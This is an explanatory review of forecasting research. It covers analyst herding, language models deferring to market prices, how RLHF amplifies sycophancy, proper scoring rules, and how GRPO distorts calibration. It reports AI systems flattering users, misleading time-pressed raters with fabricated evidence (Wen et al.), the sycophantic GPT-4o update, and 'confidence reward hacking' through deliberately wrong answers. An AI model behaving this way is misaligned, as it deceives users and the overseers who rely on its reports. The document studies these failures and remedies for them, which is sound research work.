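Stock analysts seem to exaggerate their differences from the consensus rather than herd toward it. In *Who Herds?* (2006), Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati checked whether companies' actual earnings were above or below analysts' forecasts. If an analyst honestly predicts more than the consensus, earnings should be above the forecast about as often as below it. If the analyst is herding, earnings should be above the forecast more often. In fact, earnings tended to be below forecasts that were higher than the consensus, and above forecasts that were lower. The common belief that analysts herd is therefore wrong, at least for the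 forecasts in this study.

A forecaster's employer may influence whether they copy others. In *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, Mitchell and Pearce studied the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists and found signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. Independent forecasters probably have more to gain from the publicity when a bold prediction proves right.

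Close agreement among professional forecasters is not a dependable sign of accuracy. Ottaviani and Sørensen examined the growth forecasts that *Business Week* collected each year from 1972 to 2004. For each extra percentage point of error in the average forecast, the spread of the forecasts was only about a tenth of a point wider, and that difference could be due to chance.

### Language models shown a consensus

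A language model has no career to protect, but its prompt may contain other people's forecasts. Whether it uses them well is a separate question from what it learned in training.

In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models predict companies' earnings per share for the next quarter. The models read management's discussion in quarterly reports from 2001 to 2024, along with financial data and a summary of analysts' forecasts. Each model gave its own forecast in one format and an adjustment to the analysts' average in the other. For the adjustment, the models were told to stay close to zero unless the report contained strong evidence. They saw the analysts' average in both formats, so the experiment tests the effect of starting from it rather than seeing it.

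Starting from the consensus made the models' forecasts look more like those of professional analysts. The share that fell within the range of the analysts' own forecasts rose from 41.1% to 59.5%. But the average error against actual earnings also rose. The models' rate of beating the best individual analyst fell by 7.4 percentage points, while their rate of beating the median analyst hardly changed.

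The 10.8 increase in average error is somewhat suspect. If the unit is dollars per share, as it appears to be, adjustments of at most $3 could not have caused it. The analysts' average itself must then have missed by at least $7.80 a share, which is implausible for typical quarterly earnings. A few extreme or mismatched records may account for most of the increase. The direct forecasts still do better in the comparison with the best analyst, which is less sensitive to such records. All 13 models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 might do better.

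Larger models stay close to a consensus even without such instructions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that supplies news and current prices from the prediction market Kalshi. The models' forecasts generally followed the prices but were less extreme. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 100%, even when the market price implied one, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price. On a sample of 100 events, models given only prices did almost as well on average as models given both prices and news, though the quality of their forecasts varied more.

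Following the price closely is not necessarily herding, since the price may deserve that much weight, but it makes the models' own skill hard to measure. Over 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market price 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error, so a program that copied the price would have scored about as well. The models' caution may also have been partly right, because GPT-5's probabilities matched the actual frequencies better than the market's did.

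Models can also give a consensus too little weight. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a model on questions from prediction markets, with and without showing it the price:

| What the model could use | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price, but no search | 0.103 |
| Search, but no price | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |
| The market price itself, with no model | 0.096 |

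Without search, the model's forecasts improved when it was given the price but were still worse than the price alone, so it would have done better by copying the price. With search, it had useful evidence of its own, and the price improved its forecasts further. The set contained only 76 questions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

When Alur and colleagues asked a model to read ten forecasts of the same event and produce a final one, it gave too much weight to the outliers and did worse than a simple average of the ten. This error is closer to the exaggeration seen in forecasting contests than to herding.

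### When to disagree with the market

How far a model should defer to the consensus depends on how much information the consensus reflects that the model lacks. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) measured this by having ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, without seeing the prices. Any disagreement with the market therefore came from the models' own knowledge and searches.

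Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate of the ten, beat the market price shortly after trading opened, when few people had traded. Its Brier score was 17% lower than the market's then, but 83% higher just before closing, when the price reflected news that the model had missed in its searches or had not weighed properly.

The strength of the consensus also mattered. In 303 cases, Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points. Where the price was between 40% and 60%, Claude won 80.9% of these disagreements, apparently meaning that its forecast was closer to the outcome. Where the price was below 10% or above 90%, it won only 19.8%.

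Part of this contrast follows from arithmetic. If a market gives an event a 95% chance and a model gives it 70%, the model is closer only if the event doesn't happen. If prices are accurate, that should occur in fewer than 10% of such cases, so 19.8% suggests that the market was somewhat overconfident. Claude still had a worse Brier score than the market, because its forecasts differed from the market's prices by more than the market's error justified. The groups were also small, with 68 toss-up cases and 81 strong-consensus cases, and the same market could appear in a group several times.

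These results support deferring in many cases, and the strongest evidence comes from actively traded markets. Alur and colleagues built a forecasting system, AIA Forecaster, that runs several searches, reconciles the resulting forecasts and corrects their tendency to stay too close to 50%. On 1,610 questions from such markets, the system's Brier score was 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market price. Lower scores are better, so anyone using only one of the two should have used the price.

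A weighted average of the market price and the system's forecast scored better still, at 0.106. The best weights were about two thirds on the price and one third on the forecast. For example, a price of 0.60 and a forecast of 0.90 combine to 0.70. The system was less accurate than the market overall, but its forecasts contained information that the price did not fully reflect.

Combining the two forecasts could help only because they had different errors. If the system had copied the price, averaging the two would have given 0.111 again. A developer who wants the benefit of both should get the model's own forecast before showing it the price, and set the weights using questions that have already resolved.

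## How training on raters' approval produces sycophancy

A model can copy the views of the person asking a question, as well as those of the crowd. Suppose a user writes in December 2023 that SpaceX has no hope of completing its launch and return by June, and asks for the probability. The warranted answer is 70%. A model that agrees with the user would answer "close to zero", and one that agrees with the crowd would answer 60%. A model that pleases its raters would give whatever answer the people grading it like best, such as a confident "yes".

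Training on raters' approval teaches a model to agree with users when raters give higher marks to replies that side with the user. This doesn't have to happen, because raters and users are often different people. But when users rate the replies themselves, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button, the training directly rewards pleasing the user.

Siding with the user is not always sycophancy, because users are often right and what they say is evidence.

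### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias among raters can cause a large change in a model. In one of their example prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, which it can't, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." Suppose, with invented numbers, that before RLHF a model agrees with this user 20% of the time and corrects them the other 80%, with one fixed wording for each answer. Suppose also that 55% of raters prefer the answer that agrees. By the same calculation as for the flat "yes" on the SpaceX question, the reward for agreeing is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With a weight of 0.1 on the penalty for moving away from the original model, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4.

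The odds rise by a factor of (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4, from 0.25 to 1.86, so the model now agrees with the user 65% of the time. If 55% of raters had preferred the correction, the same training would have cut agreement to 3%. Ten independent votes for the same answer, from people who are each right 55% of the time, would justify the same change in the odds, but here it comes from a single 55–45 split among raters.

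The general result covers any number of answers. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, let r be its reward, and let β be 1 divided by the penalty weight. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and divides by Z, the average of e^(βr) over the original model's answers. Therefore

new agreement rate − old agreement rate = E[A·e^(βr)]/Z − E[A] = Cov(A, e^(βr))/Z

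where the expectations and the covariance are over the original model's answers. Z is always positive. On a prompt that contains a false belief, optimization therefore increases sycophancy exactly when agreement is positively correlated with the exponentially weighted reward, e^(βr). For a whole set of such prompts, the average of Cov/Z has to be positive.

If we set the correction's reward to zero in the example, the weights are 7.44 for agreeing and 1 for correcting. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.44 − 1) = 1.03, and Z is 0.2 × 7.44 + 0.8 = 2.29. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.45, which is the rise in the probability of agreeing from 20% to 65%. The product of the two starting probabilities, here 0.2 × 0.8, is small when a model nearly always gives the same answer, so such a model changes less. A model that agreed only 1% of the time at first would end at 7%.

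### How raters' bias enters the reward

The reward model learns to favor agreement from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. To measure this bias, Shapira and colleagues convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in each pair to log-odds, then average over all pairs. If the reward model fits the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for correcting ones.

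That difference decides the direction of the change only when optimization is weak. Suppose nine in ten of the model's agreeing answers are persuasive, and 60% of raters prefer them to a correction. The other tenth are absurd, and only 1% of raters prefer them. If the correction's reward is set to zero, the persuasive answers have a reward of 0.41 and the absurd ones −4.60, so agreeing answers average −0.09. Weak optimization would slightly reduce agreement. Under stronger optimization, with a penalty weight of 0.1, the absurd answers almost disappear, the persuasive ones multiply, and agreement rises from 20% to 93%. Strong optimization can also reduce agreement when agreeing answers have the higher average reward, if a few excellent corrections have much higher rewards than anything else.

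This bias rewards whichever answer the user already believes, so collecting prompts from both sides of a debate does not remove it. More data does not cancel it either, because the bias pushes the model in the same direction, toward agreeing with the user, on many questions.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the bias. Raters may find a supportive reply kinder, even if they know the user is wrong, or they may share the user's misconception. The researchers conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that hiring separate raters would therefore reduce sycophancy.

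### Testing the theorem

Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement earns a higher reward, using prompts in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to produce 64 answers that endorse the user's view and 64 that state only the facts. Three public reward models then scored all the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the user's view had the higher average reward.

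The researchers then had a different model answer each prompt several times and kept the answer with the highest reward. As the theorem predicts, choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic where the rewards favored agreement and less sycophantic where they didn't. A version of that model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The instructions to agree and to correct also produced responses in different styles, so some of the gap may come from a preference for an encouraging tone. Not every prompt contained an error; for example, one asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. All three reward models were small, at 7 billion parameters or fewer. Even if the figure is accurate, rewards favored correction on most prompts.

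Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × ln(average e^(βr) of agreeing answers / average e^(βr) of correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. In the muscle example, λ is 0.20, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves agreement at its original 20%. They prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the original model, this one stays closest to ordinary RLHF. They did not test it, although they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty.

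The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is often only implied, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

### Early evidence

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it, and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. When a user challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer, even if the user expressed doubt about it.

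To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of that choice. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but the muscle example shows how large an effect a preference of about that size can have. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so an answer that endorses a user's false belief gains from agreeing with the user but loses from being untrue.

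Sharma and colleagues then compared sycophantic answers with corrections on 266 misconceptions. The preference model (or reward model) used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

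Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against this preference model. But two forms decreased when the researchers used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so raters' approval cannot be the only cause.

### Answers that mislead raters

Raters can also approve of wrong answers when no user has stated a belief. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After training, they approved of the models' work more often, although it was hardly more correct. The last two columns show how often they accepted a wrong answer.

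| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed the few tests the judges wrote.

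The story experiments had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiments' code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story, which was not enough to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not identify correct answers. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

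When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text was the main obstacle. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human judgments.

Wen and colleagues still show that people working under time limits accept many wrong answers, and that training can increase the number. The size of the increase is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because developers would normally let the reward model see the material.

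### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT‑4o made the model sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

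Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because it measured approval, which the new reward had also trained the model to win. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

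The episode is good evidence that optimizing for approval can cause sycophancy in a major product, but OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up reward. Chandna and colleagues also point out that user feedback differs from that of paid annotators, who have less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at someone else.

### Measurements from 2026

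Paid raters and volunteers favor agreement, but only slightly and not in every dataset. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each answer in three preference datasets endorsed the user's claims. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

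| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user is right, which weakens the theory that raters simply like flattery. But a reward model trained on these comparisons could still learn to favor agreement in general. In the table, the preference for unwarranted agreement is strongest in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. This fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and HH-RLHF has the larger gap overall.

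Replacing human raters with a language model does not necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For social harmony, Claude wrote that the judge should reward answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions, and again with instructions that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained toward the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps. The researchers had picked values likely to cause sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

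The same team tested 14 finished models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about a different person had little effect.

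Modern training therefore does not inevitably produce serious sycophancy, although we cannot tell from these figures which part of each company's training made the difference. Rates from different tests are also hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites one study in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of models' answers, and another in which the measured rate depended heavily on whether the user asked a question or made an assertion.

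### Correlated errors after preference training

Training on preferences can also make copies of a model more likely to share the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The preference stage used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model using preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. The researchers posed questions with one right and one wrong answer to copies of the same model and calculated how strongly the copies' errors were correlated.

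| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |

By the effective-number formula, ten copies of the larger model were worth about 1.9 independent judges before preference training and 1.3 after it. Each copy was right about ten percentage points more often after the training, but a developer could gain less by asking the model repeatedly. A further stage of RLVR changed the smaller model's correlation only slightly, to 0.83.

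A higher correlation between copies need not mean that the model has learned more misconceptions. Suppose each copy answers separately, and is wrong on question i with probability e_i, which averages ē over all questions. The correlation between two copies' errors is then

Var(e_i) / [ē(1 − ē)]

The correlation is 1 if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, and 0 if it is equally likely to be wrong on every question. Preference training may mainly have made the answers less random. Consistent with this, lowering the randomness setting of another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85 and barely changed accuracy.

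Each trial also used only 50 questions, all from TruthfulQA, which focuses on misconceptions and so may produce more shared errors than other subjects would. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, but the comparison before and after preference training used copies of one model, so it doesn't show that such training makes different companies' models more alike.

### Replies in defense of raters

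The evidence suggests that raters reward accuracy on most questions. Sharma and colleagues' raters usually chose the explained corrections, and the reward models in Shapira and colleagues' experiment favored correction on 60% to 70% of prompts. In the repaired story experiment, a reward model trained on ordinary preferences raised accuracy by 23 points. On the remaining prompts, however, the same optimization makes a slight preference for the wrong answer much stronger. These prompts are likely to include the misconceptions that raters find hardest to recognize.

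Another reply is that many tasks have no outcome to train on. For example, no later event will settle whether a user should forgive a friend. This is a good reason to keep using human judgment, but not to treat a rater's immediate approval as the best form of it. In Wen and colleagues' story task, the correct answers also came from people, but three to five readers had worked on each question without a time limit, while the judges who accepted so many wrong answers had three minutes.

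Better-informed raters and corrected rewards seem to reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues asked a model for sycophantic answers to their hardest misconceptions, then selected the best of 4,096 attempts at each. About 75% of the answers chosen by the Claude 2 preference model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those chosen by an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. Adding a request for truthful answers to the text that the preference model scored also reduced sycophancy, but by much less than the ideal judge did.

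Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong answers much less often than wrong answers from the models trained for approval. On the story questions, however, their explanations were generally unconvincing and left many judges unsure, because the training rewarded only the final answer.

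## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

Training on correctness removes raters' preferences from the reward, but it does not determine how to reward an answer such as "70%", which no single result can prove right. Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's honest probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score, whatever the forecaster believes.

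### The Brier score

Let q be the probability a forecaster believes and p the probability it reports. The Brier loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a loss of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

A forecaster who believes that the SpaceX launch has a 70% chance expects a loss of 0.21 for reporting 0.70, 0.22 for reporting 0.60 and 0.30 for reporting 1. The uncertainty of the event accounts for 0.21 of the expected loss, whatever the forecaster reports. Misreporting adds the squared difference between the report and the belief.

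Absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule because it rewards reporting the median outcome instead of the probability. If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.70 and reports p, the expected loss is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.70 − 0.40p. The best report is therefore 1, with an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the honest report of 0.70.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and higher is better. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The derivative with respect to p, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is positive when p < q and negative when p > q, so this rule is also strictly proper.

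The two rules differ most near 0 and 1. If a forecaster says 99% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier loss is 0.980 and the logarithmic loss is 4.6. Saying 99.9% raises the Brier loss only to 0.998, but it raises the logarithmic loss to 6.9, and saying 100% would make it infinite. Reporting 0.1% for an event the forecaster believes has a 1% chance increases the expected Brier loss by less than a hundredth as much as reporting 60% with a belief of 70%. Under the logarithmic score, the increase is about two thirds as large.

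Betting helps to explain what proper rules have in common. Imagine that a forecaster's report decides which bets it makes: it buys a "yes" share, which pays 1 if the event happens, at every price below p. With a belief of 0.70 and a report of 0.60, it misses the shares priced between 0.60 and 0.70, on which it expected to profit. With a report of 0.80, it buys shares priced between 0.70 and 0.80, on which it expects to lose. The expected cost of misreporting is

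∫ (t − q) w(t) dt, from t = q to t = p

where w(t) is the weight the rule puts on bets at price t. Positive weights at every price make the rule strictly proper. The Brier score gives every price a weight of 2, and the logarithmic score gives price t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a price of 0.50 and about 101 at 0.01.

Developers often put a floor under the logarithmic score to avoid infinite losses. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make the rule improper. If the rule treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance gets a better expected score by reporting zero. Both reports receive the same penalty if the event happens, and zero scores slightly better if it doesn't.

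### What the forecast is scored against

These proofs do not require the target to be an event. A forecaster scored against the crowd's forecast under the Brier or logarithmic score does best to report what it expects the crowd to say, just as a model trained on the crowd's forecasts learns to predict them. If it believes the launch has a 70% chance but expects the crowd to say 60%, it should report 60%. Both rules still elicit an honest forecast, but it is a forecast of the consensus. Scoring the report against users' thumbs-up clicks would likewise elicit an honest probability of approval.

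The forecast also depends on what the forecaster has read. Ye and colleagues divide a model's expected shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it didn't find, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it found. In the earlier launch example, a test report splits the launches evenly into 70% and 50% chances. A model that hasn't read the report and says 60% for every launch has no reporting gap, but its information gap under the Brier score is 0.01. A proper scoring rule gives the model a reason to look for the report only if it can search during training.

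### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing

Many questions ask for a name, a date or a number instead of a probability, and RLVR usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam that gives no credit for a blank. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

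A random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score. A model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so adding a few tests of honesty would not change the incentive much.

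This reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. An answer earns the same reward whether the stated confidence is 99% or 20%, so the reward doesn't train the model to make those numbers accurate.

One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version based on the work of Kalai and colleagues. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen threshold. Answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2 points by answering and should say it doesn't know.

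Training with a single threshold teaches the model only when to answer, but a developer can teach it to state a probability by combining many thresholds. The developer scores a stated confidence c as if the model had answered at every threshold below c and declined at every threshold above it. If threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the total reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. This equals the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

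### Adding a reward for calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with exactly this reward. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

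This second property is easy to lose. The table gives the expected reward for honest confidence under three designs. In the first row, the model deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence in it.

| Chance of being right | Correctness and Brier | Brier alone | Correctness and logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
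| 70% | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

A deliberately wrong answer scores higher than an honest attempt that is 90% likely to succeed if the Brier score is the only reward. A deliberately wrong answer also scores higher under a reward that combines correctness with the logarithmic score, whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Increasing the bonus for correctness shrinks this range but never eliminates it, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit. A reward that combines correctness with the Brier score has the same problem if the Brier term has more weight than the correctness term.

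Tan and colleagues call this behavior confidence reward hacking and report that it can arise when models train on practical datasets. They also show that a developer can avoid encouraging it while keeping an unlimited penalty for confident errors. One of their designs gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The expected reward for honest confidence, p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), always rises with p.

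Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems and, separately, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy.

| Test and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
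| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics, correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 |

A model that claimed certainty every time and was right 63% of the time would also score 0.37, so the stated confidence was probably almost useless. The combined reward fixed most of this with little loss of accuracy.

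The improvement came mainly from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its HotpotQA error only to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

A developer could get much of the same benefit by training a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. This second model had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, but the approach requires training and running two models. On six other datasets, the HotpotQA model trained with the combined reward had an average calibration error of 0.21, which is still large but well below the 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone and the 0.40 for the original model. That model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

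### How GRPO can undo a proper rule

A proper scoring rule is not enough if the training algorithm changes the reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the step that changes the objective. In a group of G forecasts, subtracting the average only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, which makes it smaller without changing its direction.

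As in the earlier example of four SpaceX forecasts, the division gives more weight to the outcome for which the rewards are closer together. To derive the effect in general, let r₁(p) and r₀(p) be the rewards for reporting p if the event does and doesn't happen. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the group's average rewards in those two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ the standard deviations. In a large group, the expected value of the divided reward is approximately

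q × (r₁(p) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − q) × (r₀(p) − μ₀)/σ₀

Without the two divisors, this would be the ordinary expected score minus a constant, and the best report would be q. The divisors change the weights on the two outcomes, as if the event's probability were

q* = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

Since the rule is proper, the best report is now q*.

To see the size of this tilt, suppose the model's forecasts cluster around m. A small change in the report changes the Brier reward by 2(1 − m) per unit if the event happens and by 2m if it doesn't. The standard deviations are therefore in the ratio (1 − m) to m, which gives

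odds of q* = (odds of q) × (odds of m)

If the true probability is 70% and the forecasts cluster there, the target is 84% rather than 70%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target rises to 93%, and then to 97%. The target moves toward 100% for any true probability above 50%, and toward 0% for any below 50%.

Choosing another smooth proper rule doesn't remove the tilt. In the betting picture, the reward changes at a rate of (1 − m)w(m) if the event happens and m·w(m) if it doesn't, so the weight w(m) cancels from the ratio of the two rates. There is no tilt at the start if the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the two standard deviations are then equal, but it appears as the model becomes more consistent.

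In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this behavior in two experiments that used the logarithmic score as the reward. In the first, they simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden probability of yes. A minimal model learned to choose a forecast from 1% to 99% for each category. When trained with GRPO, it chose 99% for every category whose probability was above one half and 1% for every category whose probability was below one half.

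In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The correct answers came from a large set of real experiments.

| Experiment | Measure | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated questions | Calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 |
| Simulated questions | Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Gene experiments | Calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
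| Gene experiments | Accuracy | 67% | 68% |

Accuracy here counts only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked accuracy would have missed the problem. Models trained with PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, were also well calibrated. The gene result shows the effect of continuing GRPO training after the model's score on validation questions had started to fall, which happened early in the run. A developer who watched that score could have stopped sooner with less damage.

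Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. In a large group, the target for outcome k is proportional to

q_k / (σ_k + ε)

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome k occurs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With several outcomes, the result need not be overconfidence. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the targets are about 67%, 20% and 13%. If they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the targets are about 33%, 40% and 27%, and the wrong candidate becomes the favorite. The forecast becomes more extreme whenever likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations.

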